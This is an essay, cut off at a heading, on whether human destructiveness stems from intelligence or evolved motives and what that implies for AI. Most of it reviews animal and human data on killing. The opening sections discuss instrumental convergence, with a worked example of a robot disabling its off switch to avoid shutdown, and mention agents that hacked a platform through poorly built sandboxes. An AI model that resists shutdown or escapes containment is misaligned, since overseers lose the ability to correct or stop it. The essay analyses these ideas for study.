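# Does human destructiveness come from intelligence or from evolved motivations? The evidence and what it implies for AI

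## Two explanations of human destructiveness, and why they matter for AI

Human destructiveness means killing people and animals and ruining what they depend on, as in murder, war and the extinction of other species. There are two broad explanations for it. One is that intelligence is the cause, because an agent that can plan, make weapons and foresee threats will end up doing great harm whatever it wants. The other is that the cause is a set of motives, such as rage, fear of rivals and desire for rank, which natural selection gave humans and which intelligence only helps them act on. The question now matters in practice because companies are building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that grow more capable every year and did not evolve by natural selection. If intelligence itself makes agents destructive, these systems should be dangerous too, but if evolved motives do, the systems may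 lack what makes humans destructive.

### The 2019 dispute

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argued that the drive to dominate comes from evolution rather than intelligence. People fear an AI takeover, they wrote, because they "conflate intelligence with the drive to achieve dominance". Intelligence is only the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and it doesn't supply the goal. In animals, natural selection did, by building the drives to survive and reproduce into even the simplest nervous systems. Intelligence also helped our primate ancestors win rank, so humans find it hard to imagine intelligence without a drive to dominate. AI did not evolve this way, they argued, and its makers can give it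 whatever goals they choose.

Zador and LeCun drew their evidence mostly from animals. Female Asian elephants live in tightly cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Both sexes belong to one of the most intelligent species, so intelligence can't explain the difference. Zador and LeCun concluded that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. They also claimed that the humans who seek power are rarely the smartest, but gave no data.

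Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered with a toy problem in a Facebook thread later transcribed as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The problem is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions to maximize its reward. The agent gets reward only for fetching coffee. A human has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best policy for fetching coffee then includes pressing the button. The model contains "no hatred, no desire for power, no built-in emotions", and no survival instinct.

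### The coffee robot in numbers

Russell attached no penalty to pressing the button. An invented example can add one and use a milder action, in which the robot disables its off switch but leaves the human alone. Suppose the coffee is worth 10 points, the human switches the robot off one time in ten, and the effort of disabling the switch carries a penalty of 0.5 points. A robot that leaves the switch alone averages 0.9 × 10 = 9 points, while one that disables it gets 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. If the penalty is 1.5 points instead, disabling the switch yields only 8.5, so the robot does better to leave it alone.

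In general, if the coffee is worth *V*, the chance of shutdown is *p*, and disabling the off switch loses *c* in value, then disabling it is the better choice when *V* − *c* > (1 − *p*)*V*, which simplifies to *pV* > *c*. In Russell's version *c* is zero, so any chance of shutdown is enough.

| Situation | Leave the switch | Disable it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cost, as in Russell's version | 9 | 10 | Disable |
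| Cost of 0.5 | 9 | 9.5 | Disable |
| Cost of 1.5 | 9 | 8.5 | Leave |
| Cost of 0.5, and a 20% chance that people retaliate and stop the robot | 9 | 7.5 | Leave |
| Cost of 0.5, and a penalty of 50 for tampering | 9 | −40.5 | Leave |
| Cost of 1.5, but the task is worth 100 | 90 | 98.5 | Disable |

The fourth row covers Zador's objection that, unless the robot is omnipotent, attacking humans carries a considerable risk that they will retaliate or will have built protector robots for this case. With the numbers above, disabling is a bad bet if the risk of retaliation is more than 5%.

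LeCun's main objection is the penalty in the fifth row. LeCun wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, and rather incompetent to leave out a way of adding new terms later. LeCun also pointed out, correctly, that the incentive ends when the coffee arrives, because once nothing of value remains to be won, *pV* is zero and any cost outweighs it. But this only helps with tasks that end. Another commenter in the thread, Elliot Olds, had used the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, which is a task that never ends.

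The safeguard also has to cover the right actions. A penalty for hurting people would not stop a robot from locking its off switch out of reach. Zador offered a similar scenario as reassurance, saying that an omnipotent robot could put a forcefield around the switch and would not need to kill anyone. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes to avoid. Richard Mallah, also in the thread, said that there are too many such caveats to write them all into an objective, and that commercial pressure pushes companies to sell AI before they have got it right.

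The arithmetic settles less than either side wanted. Russell is clearly right that a robot can have a reason to resist shutdown without a survival instinct. Whether that reason wins depends on what the robot would lose by resisting and how much the task is worth. LeCun and Zador have a point here, since people can set many of those losses. The last row, where a safeguard strong enough for one task fails for a bigger one, worries optimists least and pessimists most. A more capable robot would also change the numbers, because it could find easier ways to disable the switch or escape retaliation.

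### Final goals, instrumental goals and convergence

The coffee robot is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that some means are useful for a very wide range of ends. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines final goals as the ends an agent values for their own sake, and instrumental goals as those it adopts only as means. If instrumental convergence holds, an observer who knows nothing about an agent's final goals can still predict some of its instrumental ones.

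The idea goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) that harmless goals do not guarantee harmless systems. He said that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would tend to protect itself, guard its goals against change, improve itself and gather resources. In a March 2008 talk, he used a chess-playing robot as an example (Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). An unplugged robot can't play chess, so a future in which it is unplugged scores very badly by its own measure. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, and the goal of playing chess gives the robot no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

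The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the claim and, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. This is very close to what Zador and LeCun said about means and ends. Both camps agree that intelligence does not bring with it a wish to dominate. They disagree about Bostrom's next step, his argument that an agent that wants only to calculate the digits of pi would still, in many situations, have reason to acquire resources and remove threats to itself.

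Bostrom's thesis requires a final goal that extends some way into the future, and he noted that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks advanced technology or faces rivals of similar power. Omohundro allowed exceptions too, and in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) he mentions the goal of turning oneself off. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) likewise limits the claim to systems with a specific goal that staying active would serve. Philosophers have since criticized and defended the thesis in much more detail.

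Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom disliked the term because it suggests the kind of psychological urge people feel. He pointed out that most people file tax returns, but we don't say they have a drive to do so. From here on, "drive" means an evolved motivation, such as rage or the desire for rank, and the tendencies on Omohundro's list are called instrumental goals.

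### The argument since 2019

At a conference in India in February 2026, LeCun again traced the human desire for domination to "us being social animals who crave prestige", and said that machines would have it only if people hardwired it into them (ThePrint, *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence*, 2026). In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents had done exactly what their operators asked, and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. In terms of the coffee robot, he was saying that the engineers set the penalty for misbehaving too low. His diagnosis is fair, but it also implies that agents can do damage without wanting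 to dominate anyone, which was Russell's point.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, tried to mediate in 2019. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem of misaligned values, while Russell was not. Forlini reports that by October 2026, Bengio and Hinton were deeply concerned about AI's risks but LeCun was not.

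Others besides LeCun make the argument from evolution. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to analyze what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI risk. Among 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk, six chains of reasoning included the idea that AI is designed rather than evolved and so lacks the drives behind such harm. Across the whole debate, 40% of the root disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts and 11% about values. The podcast's guests don't represent experts in general, but the large share of disagreements about causes is encouraging in one way, because evidence can bear on them.

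### Proximate and ultimate causes

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) makes the fullest recent case that human destructiveness comes from evolved motives. Organisms had to compete for resources, so natural selection gave them a drive to acquire those resources and keep others from consuming them. Heylighen argues that this same instinct for dominance lies behind wars, coups and poisonings. Developers and users, by contrast, select AI for usefulness, which if anything favours submissive systems.

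Biologists would separate two kinds of cause in this argument. The proximate cause of a behaviour is the mechanism that produces it now, such as a hormone, a feeling or a calculation. The ultimate cause is the evolutionary reason the mechanism exists. In Heylighen's example, an animal spits out a bitter berry. The proximate cause is the bad taste, and the ultimate cause is that ancestors who swallowed such berries were more likely to die of poisoning. The animal doesn't need to know anything about poison. Similarly, a man who hits a rival in a bar may be thinking only of the insult, even if his kind of temper spread because it once helped men win mates.

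AI's lack of an evolutionary past rules out the ultimate cause, but not necessarily every proximate one. Another process, most obviously training, might install a similar mechanism. An agent might also reach the same behaviour through means-ends reasoning, without any feeling, as the coffee robot does. Omohundro made this point against critics who thought the argument applied only to evolved systems. He said that evolution makes it easy to see why organisms protect and copy themselves, but anything with a goal can have the same reasons to do so.

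### What "destructive" can mean

Much of the confusion in this area comes from using "destructiveness" to mean three different things: the desire to do harm, how often the average individual does harm, and the total damage. Suppose a town of 100,000 people has five killings a year, while a country of 100 million has 1,000. The town is five times as violent per person, with 5 deaths per 100,000 a year against 1, but the country has 200 times as many deaths. We can't infer motive from either figure, because a pilot who bombs a city on orders may feel no anger, and a furious toddler does negligible damage.

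Rates of killing also need labels, because researchers measure them differently. Studies of animals often report the share of all deaths caused by members of the same species, while criminologists count homicides per 100,000 people a year. The two measures can diverge because a population that loses many members to disease has a smaller share of violent deaths, even if its members kill one another just as often.

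### Three explanations and their predictions

Separating those meanings makes the two explanations testable and allows for a third that combines them. The intelligence explanation is that destructive behaviour increases with cognitive capacity (the ability to learn, plan and solve problems), whatever the agent wants. The motivation explanation is that destructive behaviour occurs only when an agent has specific drives. The joint explanation is that an agent's motives determine whether it causes harm and to whom, while its cognitive capacity determines how much harm it can do.

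| Explanation | Across species | Between people | Over history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Cleverer species kill their own kind more often | People with higher test scores are more violent | Violent deaths per person rise as knowledge grows |
| Motivation | Killing follows rivalry over mates, territory or rank, regardless of brain size | Violence follows sex, age and temperament, and high scores do not raise it | Rates follow fear, rivalry and law, and knowledge alone does not raise them |
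| Joint | Motives settle which species kill, and capacity settles how many victims a group can claim | Motives settle who attacks, and capacity settles the damage per attack | The rate may fall while the worst possible event grows |

None of these tests fully separates the two explanations. Intelligence and the desire for rank may have evolved together in social primates, as Zador and LeCun suggest, so a link between brain size and killing could come from either. Intelligence may also restrain people. Someone who foresees prison or revenge has more reason not to attack, just as the coffee robot does better to leave the switch alone if tampering with it would bring retaliation. A finding that more intelligent people are less violent would therefore count against the simple intelligence explanation, but it would not show that intelligence has no effect.

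The motivation explanation has its own weakness. It becomes circular if the only evidence for a drive to kill is the killing itself. The best tests change the motive while keeping intelligence roughly constant, or compare animals with similar intelligence but different motives.

### Harm without hostility

All the predictions in the table concern violence, but much destruction involves none. Side-effect harm is damage that an agent does while pursuing an ordinary aim, without any wish to harm. For example, people hunting for food can drive a species to extinction. Homicide rates don't measure this harm, and a search for hostile motives wouldn't find it. Hunger is an evolved motive, but almost any aim that uses up resources could have the same effect. A finding that human violence depends on rage or status would therefore not explain side-effect harm, which needs its own test.

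The 2019 debate reached the same point through economics. LeCun wrote that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, arguing that people set up fossil-fuel companies to make a profit, not to endanger anyone, and that this objective left out damage to the atmosphere. Economists call such damage an externality. LeCun replied that societies have always dealt with bad incentives by changing them through laws, taxes and contracts, and that engineers can rewrite a machine's objective far more easily than a legislature can reform a company. Bengio accepted much of this but worried that as agents become more powerful, a badly chosen objective does more damage and leaves less time to correct it. When agents were weak, the damage was limited and local, and people could correct it afterwards.

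## Which mammals kill their own kind

If intelligence makes animals destructive, clever species should kill their own kind more often than less clever ones. *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence* (Gómez, Verdú and colleagues, 2016), the largest comparison of species, uses records of more than four million deaths in 1,024 mammal species, about a fifth of all mammals. It also covers about 600 human populations from the Palaeolithic to the present. For each species, it calculates the lethal violence rate, the percentage of all recorded deaths caused by members of the same species.

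The average was 0.30%, or three deaths in a thousand. This figure adjusts for how closely species are related, so fifty similar mouse species don't count as fifty independent cases. The researchers found reports of killing in almost 40% of the species, and the true share is probably higher, because there is little information on many of the others. Killing was rare among bats, whales, rabbits and hares, and common among primates. An animal's reputation is a poor guide to how often it kills its own kind. The public radio station WVIK (2016) noted from the same data that chinchillas kill each other more often than brown bears do, and New Zealand sea lions more often than lions.

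Species that live in groups killed their own kind at higher rates than solitary ones, and territorial species did so at higher rates than non-territorial ones. *The evolutionary level of human violence* (2016), a post on the biology blog Why Evolution Is True, attributes this to competition, since both ways of life bring animals into conflict over mates, food and land. The motivation explanation predicts roughly this pattern.

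### Inferring a rate from relatives

Gómez and colleagues also asked how violent we would expect humans to be based only on their place in the mammal family tree. The blog post illustrates the method with an example of ten closely related bird species, nine of which have crests. Their common ancestor probably had a crest too, because one species losing its crest is more likely than nine gaining theirs separately.

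The same reasoning works for numbers. Suppose a species' rate is unknown, but its closest relative has a rate of 4%, a more distant one 1%, and a very distant one 0%. The plain average is 1.7%, but close relatives are more informative, so the estimate should give them more weight. With weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, the estimate is 2.7%.

This only works if related species have similar levels of lethal violence. The researchers tested this with Pagel's lambda, a statistic that is 0 when related species are no more alike than unrelated ones, and 1 when they are as alike as they would be if the trait had drifted at random along the branches of the evolutionary tree. For lethal violence it was 0.60, so related species do tend to be similar, but lineages can also change. Even chimpanzees and bonobos, which are very close relatives, differ strongly.

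The inferred rate was low in the earliest mammals, rose to 2.3% around the origin of primates and fell slightly to 1.8% in the common ancestor of the apes. The predicted rate for humans was 2.0%. It was 1.9% when the model ignored group living and territory, and 2.1% when it included them. The calculation used no human death records, although some versions used data on Neanderthals.

Brian Ferguson, an anthropologist who studies war, objected to reading the 2% as the strength of a human instinct to kill, in comments that the journalist John Horgan published as *War Scholar Critiques New Study of Roots of Violence*. Ferguson argued that a species can have the capacity to kill without an inborn inclination to do it, and that a capacity depends more on circumstances than an inclination does. He also pointed to *Ardipithecus ramidus*, a relative of early humans that lived about 4.4 million years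 ago. Its males were only slightly larger than its females, and its teeth show almost no sign of fighting between males. If our ancestors resembled it, violence did not continue unbroken from violent apes to humans.

The family tree also can't separate the effects of intelligence from those of motives, because relatives share brains as well as temperaments.

### Human societies against the prediction

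Gómez and colleagues then used skeletons, written records and ethnographers' reports to compare the predicted 2% with actual human deaths. They sorted societies into four types: bands (small nomadic groups), tribes (mostly settled villages with little hierarchy), chiefdoms (hierarchical societies built on kinship) and states.

| Type of society | Lethal violence rate compared with the predicted 2% |
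|---|---|
| Prehistoric bands and tribes | About the same |
| Chiefdoms | Higher |
| Present-day bands and tribes | Higher |
| Historic and present-day states | Lower |

Ferguson read the figure for chiefdoms off the published chart as about 8 or 9%. The researchers suggested that rates in present-day bands and tribes are high because records of living people are more detailed than archaeological ones, many of these groups now live at higher densities, and some have had contact with violent colonial societies.

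The rate stayed near 2% through prehistory, rose above that in most historic periods and then fell markedly over the last 500 years. *How Human Violence Stacks Up Against Other Killer Animals* (Engelhaupt, 2016) gives 12% of recorded deaths for the medieval period and 1.33% for the last century. *Are Humans as Lethal today as in the Middle Ages?*, on medieval.eu, draws on the same research but gives 7.7 to 8.1% for the Iron and Middle Ages. The samples within each period vary so much that different ways of averaging might explain the gap. The safer claim is that the medieval rate was several times the predicted one.

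Skeletal remains can understate past violence because many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone, and they can overstate it if they come from a mass grave on a battlefield. Gómez and colleagues checked for both biases. Where they had skeletons and official statistics from the same period, the skeletons did not give lower rates of violent death than the statistics, and the most violent periods were not those with the most organized warfare.

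These swings are evidence against any simple version of the intelligence explanation, because human brains did not grow and shrink as the rates rose and fell. Genetic change is also too slow to explain the swings, as the biologist Mark Pagel pointed out in a commentary that Ferguson quotes. An inherited drive could still contribute if circumstances such as law or rivalry between chiefs determine how often people act on it. The comparison rules out changes in innate ability as the cause, but not the effect of what people had learned, since human knowledge grew over the same centuries.

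### Killing adults and killing infants

A single rate of killing also doesn't show who the victims were. The 2016 figures for animals combine infanticide, cannibalism and fights between groups, and also include maternal abandonment and accidental injury. Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026) objected in *Origins of violence* that these kinds of killing have different functions and victims. An adult usually runs little risk in killing an infant, but it may die attacking another adult unless it is part of a group that clearly outnumbers the victim.

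Majolo and colleagues studied 100 kinds of wild, group-living primates, including humans. For each one, they recorded whether adults had ever killed adults of their own group, adults of another group, or infants. They also gathered data on mild aggression, such as threats, chases and bites that are not life-threatening. Adults had killed infants in 65% of these kinds of primates, adults of other groups in 22%, and adults of their own group in 19%.

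They then asked which of these behaviours had evolved together, allowing for shared ancestry. On a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one, killing adults inside the group correlated at 0.52 with killing adults outside it. Infanticide correlated at 0.48 with killing adults inside the group and at 0.44 with killing adults outside it. These links are moderate and uncertain (the plausible range for the 0.52 figure runs from 0.01 to 0.87), and they were clearer for male killers than for female ones. Mild aggression in primates had no clear link to any kind of killing.

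This complicates the motivation explanation because it suggests that killing can come from several motives rather than from a high level of one aggressive drive. Most contests over rank are mild, so an animal could care a great deal about dominance without being especially dangerous. Zador and LeCun argue that AI is safe because it lacks "the drive to dominate", but that is one of several motives that can lead to killing.

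As Majolo and colleagues acknowledge, their primate data record only whether a species kills its own kind, so one death in decades of fieldwork counts the same as a death every month. Some species may also be recorded as not killing only because nobody saw it happen. The researchers found seven species that kill adults but that an earlier dataset listed as not doing so.

*Killing conspecific adults in mammals* (Gómez, Verdú and González-Megías, 2021) counted adult victims separately from infants and found reports of adult killing in at least 352 mammal species. Males killed adults in 320 of these species and females in 133. Killing by males was more common in species where males are larger than females, and in species where males have weapons for fighting each other, such as antlers or large canine teeth. Males were reported to kill adults in 37% of species with such weapons and 16% of species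 without them. Females were more likely to kill adults in species where infanticide occurs, which suggests that many of them were defending their young.

Males seem to kill when competing for mates, and females seem to kill to protect their offspring. Both findings favour the motivation explanation, although weapons also increase the capacity to kill. Antlers, for example, evolve because males compete, and they make that competition deadlier.

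Most of these deaths probably resulted from fights that went too far. Gómez and colleagues found records of deliberate adult killing in only 47 species, of which 24 were rodents, 13 primates and 10 carnivores. Rodents have more species than any other group of mammals, as d'Isa, Bebas and colleagues (2026) note in *Killing behaviors in rodents*, so their higher count doesn't mean they are especially prone to killing. The rodent records do show that an animal can kill deliberately without a primate's brain.

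Humans stand out more when only killings of adults are counted than when killings of all ages are pooled. The anthropologist Richard Wrangham told Engelhaupt that chimpanzees and other primates that kill their own kind mostly kill infants, whereas humans frequently kill adults. He put humans in a very small "adult-killing club" with a few social carnivores, such as wolves, lions and spotted hyenas. If that is right, the 2% predicted from other primates and the 2% found in prehistoric humans consist largely of different kinds of death, so the match between them is much less impressive than it looks.

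### Meerkats, mongooses and ants

The meerkat, a small African mongoose, had the highest rate in the 2016 data. Other meerkats cause over 19% of meerkat deaths, according to a chart reproduced by Why Evolution Is True. This is nearly ten times the rate predicted for humans, whose brains are far larger. The killers are often mothers. Dominant females routinely kill the pups of subordinate females in their group, according to Live Science's *Do Animals Murder Each Other?*, while males do not kill infants at all, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

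Meerkats look quite different if we count only adult deaths in fights between groups. *Fighting force and experience combine to determine contest success* (Green, Thompson and Cant, 2022) compiles yearly death rates from such fights.

| Population | Median share of adults who die each year in conflict between groups |
|---|---|
| Subsistence farming societies | 0.6% |
| Banded mongooses | 0.4% |
| Chimpanzees | 0.3% |
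| Hunter-gatherers | 0.2% |
| Meerkats | 0.0% (mean 0.2%) |

Meerkats are the most murderous mammal by one measure and at the bottom of the table by another, but neither measures how much they want to kill. The share of deaths caused by a species' own members depends partly on how fragile the victims are, because a newborn pup may die of a bite that an adult would survive. It also depends on the attacker's physical ability to kill, so a furious rabbit may do little harm to another rabbit. Some deaths also go unnoticed. The dolphin biologist Richard Connor told Engelhaupt that a dolphin could swim away from a fight apparently unhurt and die of internal bleeding, so whales and dolphins may be less peaceful than their very low recorded rates suggest.

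Banded mongooses, relatives of the meerkat, are the better example of small animals at war. In the Ugandan population that Green and colleagues studied, rival groups form battle lines before they bite and wrestle. Where the cause of death is known, conflict between groups accounts for 20% of infant deaths and at least 10% of adult deaths, according to *Collective self-assessment in banded mongoose intergroup contests* (Rayner, Green and colleagues, 2025).

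Rayner and colleagues studied how much information mongooses use when they decide to fight. They had records of 633 contests over 21 years, 253 of them detailed enough to analyze. If each side assessed the other, fewer contests should have turned physical when the winners had many males, because a strong enemy would discourage the weaker side. The researchers found no such effect. Contests were more likely to turn physical when the losing side had many males, regardless of the winners' strength. Mongoose groups apparently decide based on their own numbers, which is less demanding than assessing both sides. This simpler method is enough to produce wars about as deadly per adult as those in some human societies.

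Ability still affects who wins. In 90 contests that Green and colleagues analyzed, the side with more males tended to win, as did the side whose senior male was older. Senior males were usually not the heaviest in their groups, but older males had been in more fights, so their advantage may come from experience. This is a small piece of evidence for the joint explanation, since rivalry over territory and mates starts the fight and what the animals have learned may help decide it.

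De Dreu and Triki (2022) report in *Intergroup conflict* that wars between colonies of social insects such as ants and bees can kill tens of thousands. An ant's brain is minute, so large-scale killing does not require much individual intelligence. Some colonies are enormous, though, so the total death toll is a poor guide to the risk each ant faces.

De Dreu and Triki also offer a general model in which five factors affect whether an individual joins a fight between groups: the material gain it can expect, the gain in status, its concern for its own group, its attitude to the other group, and the threat the other group poses. Some of these factors may be absent in some species. All five concern what an animal wants, likes or fears, rather than its intelligence. Intelligence could matter later, when the group has to coordinate its members, but ants coordinate with very simple nervous systems.

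### Does brain size predict killing?

Finding out whether cleverer animals generally kill more would take a comparison of brain size and killing across many species, not just a few striking ones, and nobody seems to have published one. In 2021, Gómez and colleagues tested seven traits against adult killing, including group size, diet and mating system. Majolo and colleagues controlled for five traits. Neither set included brain size.

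The closest evidence on whether brain size predicts killing is a study of quarrels. In *Large brains and groups associated with high rates of agonism in primates*, Cowl and Shultz compared 45 populations of 23 primate species, counting threats, submission, displacement and attacks between females. Females in larger-brained species had more of these encounters overall, but the rate for each pair of females was not linked to brain size and was lower in larger groups.

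A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. A female in a group of five females has four possible opponents, and one in a group of twenty has nineteen. If each pair quarrels twice a month in the small group and once a month in the large one, the first female has 8 quarrels a month and the second has 19, even though each of the second female's relationships is calmer. Larger-brained primates may therefore quarrel more simply because they live in larger groups. The result is also weak evidence about killing, because mild and lethal aggression are only weakly linked.

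Cooperation provides another indirect test, because animals can kill an adult far more safely in a group. *Socioecology, but not cognition, predicts male coalitions across primates* (2014) covers 38 species and reports no evolutionary link between cognitive measures and how often males form coalitions, which suggests that forming them doesn't require especially high intelligence.

Majolo and colleagues nevertheless see a role for intelligence. Killing an adult is easier for attackers who can cooperate, choose where to ambush and judge how many attackers they need. The researchers suspect that most other primates, with the possible exception of chimpanzees, kill adults without planning, for instance when a fight between groups happens to leave one animal isolated. On this view, intelligence lets an animal that already wants to kill a rival arrange the opportunity instead of waiting for it,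 but doesn't create the wish to kill. This joint explanation fits the human record of killing adults better than intelligence or motivation alone. It is still a hypothesis, and data that show only whether a killing ever happened can't test it.

Intelligence would be hard to measure even in a direct comparison. Whales and elephants have larger brains than humans, partly because they have larger bodies. Researchers can correct for body size or measure only the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, but the choice can change which species rank highest. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* (2025), a review of research on self-restraint in animals, describes the idea that brain size predicts cognitive ability as "highly controversial". The idea has some support, since across 39 species of carnivore, those with larger brains for their bodies were better at solving problems. But Powell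 and Barton note in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates* that recent studies contradict one another on whether social life or ecology matters more for the size of primate brains.

The same review covers research in which primates with larger brains did better on tests of inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulsive response. If so, a larger brain might help an animal plan an attack but also help it hold back from one. A correlation between brain size and deaths would combine these opposite effects, so it could be near zero even if both were strong.

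### Elephants and orangutans

Zador and LeCun's elephant example avoids most of these difficulties because it compares the sexes within one species. Males seem to be the more dangerous sex in many other mammals too. In their 2021 survey, Gómez and colleagues found that males had killed other males in at least 232 mammal species, while females had killed other females in only 35. Differences in intelligence between the sexes are very unlikely to explain that gap.

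However, the example doesn't prove as much as Zador and LeCun wanted. They connected dominance to testosterone, but males in many species also have larger bodies and better weapons, which make their fights more lethal. Females kill too. They have been recorded committing infanticide in about 89 species, compared with about 119 for males, and female meerkats are among those that do it most. Bull elephants also sometimes kill each other, despite their great intelligence.

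LeCun has also argued that orangutans are highly intelligent but have no desire to dominate because they are not social. Solitary mammals do kill their own kind at lower rates than social ones, which partly supports him. But male orangutans are much larger than females, and across mammals this size difference is associated with lethal fights between males. Male orangutans also frequently force females to mate, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a solitary animal has no wish to impose its will on others. Forced mating is usually not lethal, so these death rates don't include it.

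## Chimpanzees and bonobos: similar minds, different rates of killing

Chimpanzees and bonobos allow a much closer comparison than a survey of mammals. They are each other's closest living relatives, having shared an ancestor one to two million years ago, and are also the closest living relatives of humans. Chimpanzees in many places kill members of neighbouring communities, but nobody has confirmed a deliberate killing by a wild bonobo. If the two apes are about equally intelligent, something other than intelligence must explain that difference.

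### Sixteen tests of intelligence

*Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees* (Herrmann, Hare and colleagues, 2010) compared 34 bonobos and 106 chimpanzees on the same 16 tasks. All the apes were orphans of the illegal bushmeat trade living in African sanctuaries, where most spent the day in forest, and none had taken such tests before. One task required an ape to remember where a person had hidden a reward, and another to use a stick to pull in food that was out of reach. Two tasks tested "theory of mind", the understanding of what others see and intend. In one of these the ape had to follow a person's gaze, and in the other it had to work out what a person was trying to do.

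| Type of task | Chimpanzees, correct trials (females / males) | Bonobos, correct trials (females / males) | Reliable difference between species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating hidden rewards | 69% / 73% | 71% / 67% | None |
| Judging quantities | 67% / 68% | 64% / 66% | None |
| Tools and physical causes | 66% / 65% | 57% / 48% | Chimpanzees better |
| Learning by watching | 16% / 10% | 13% / 5% | None |
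| Communicating by gesture | 58% / 56% | 59% / 46% | None |
| Theory of mind | 40% / 41% | 51% / 54% | Bonobos better |

Both differences remained when the researchers compared the bonobos with only 34 chimpanzees, matched to them in age and sex. The differences also fit how the animals behave in the wild. Chimpanzees use many kinds of tools to get food, while bonobos use very few and are shyer and more tolerant of one another.

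Neither difference looks like a good explanation for killing. Chimpanzees kill with their hands and teeth, so skill with tools gives them little advantage. Reading another animal's intentions ought to help in an ambush, but bonobos did better at that. However, the tests did not measure planning or the ability to coordinate an attack, which may matter most here, and chimpanzees could have an undetected advantage in those.

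### Who kills whom

In *Lethal Aggression in Pan Is Better Explained by Adaptive Strategies*, Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014) pooled five decades of records from 18 chimpanzee communities and four bonobo communities. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees in 15 of the 18 communities. Observers saw 58 of these, inferred 41 from strong evidence such as wounds on a body, and only suspected the other 53. The bonobo records contained one suspected killing in a combined 92 years of observation.

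The gap between the species depends heavily on which chimpanzees we compare with bonobos. Adjusted for years of observation, the fitted killing rate was about 30 times the bonobo rate in eastern chimpanzees but only about twice the bonobo rate in western chimpanzees, a difference that could easily be chance. In 92 years of observing bonobos, we would expect about 30 killings at the eastern rate and about two at the western rate. The roughly 15-fold difference between two populations of the same species is very hard to attribute to intelligence.

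Wilson and colleagues wanted to settle an older argument about whether the killing is natural. Some researchers, including Ferguson, have attributed it to people cutting down forests, bringing in disease and sometimes feeding the animals. If so, chimpanzees should kill most where humans disturb them most. The rival view is that killing is an evolved strategy that animals use when it is likely to bring them more food, land or mates at little risk.

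The data favoured the view that killing is an evolved strategy. The best of 16 statistical models used only the number of adult males in a community and population density, and the evidence for it was 6.8 times as strong as for a model based on three measures of human impact. The highest killing rate was at Ngogo, a community in Uganda's Kibale National Park that people had never fed and had disturbed relatively little. Observers recorded no killings at Bossou, the site that humans had changed most. The killing rate also did not rise over the decades, once the researchers allowed for the growing number of communities under study.

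The model's results are less secure because they depend on which data are included. Without Ngogo, only density had a clear effect, and when the suspected killings or the bonobos were added, only the number of males did. The details of the attacks are more convincing. Males made up 92% of the attackers. In 62 of the 99 killings that observers saw or inferred, the victim came from another community, even though chimpanzees rarely meet outsiders and could attack their own companions every day. At the Kanyawara site, they met members of other communities on only 1.9% of observation days.

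*A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* reports that chimpanzees and human hunter-gatherers kill members of other groups at similar rates. The similarity may come from a common ancestor, or each species may have evolved the behaviour separately. The paper also describes the first such killing recorded in a savannah chimpanzee community, in Tanzania's Issa Valley.

### When numbers make killing cheap

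In 30 attacks between communities for which Wilson and colleagues knew the numbers on each side, the attackers outnumbered the defenders by a median of eight to one. The imbalance-of-power hypothesis predicts such uneven attacks. Wrangham proposed the hypothesis in *Evolution of Coalitionary Killing* to explain why a few species, including chimpanzees and wolves, regularly kill adults of neighbouring groups. Earlier explanations of war often relied on things that only humans have, such as weapons or patriarchal ideology, so they could not explain killing by wolves.

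The hypothesis requires that neighbouring groups compete for territory and that the parties in which animals travel vary a good deal in size. Chimpanzees meet the second condition because they have a fission-fusion society, in which members of a community split into small parties and rejoin over hours or days. A patrol of ten males may therefore come across a neighbour feeding alone.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that removing a rival benefits an attacker by *b*, a serious injury harms it by *d*, and the chance of such an injury is *q*. The attacker benefits on average when *b* > *qd*. If an injury does 50 times as much harm as the rival's death does good, the risk must be below 2% for the attacker to benefit. Two well-matched males might each face a risk of 20% or more, so they would never fight to the death. If eight males held down one victim, each might face a risk of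 only 1%, and they would benefit from killing it.

If *b* is zero in the formula, no advantage in numbers makes an attack worthwhile. An imbalance of power can therefore explain when chimpanzees kill only if they already have something to gain or some wish to do it, and the hypothesis doesn't account for that gain or wish.

### What Ngogo gained

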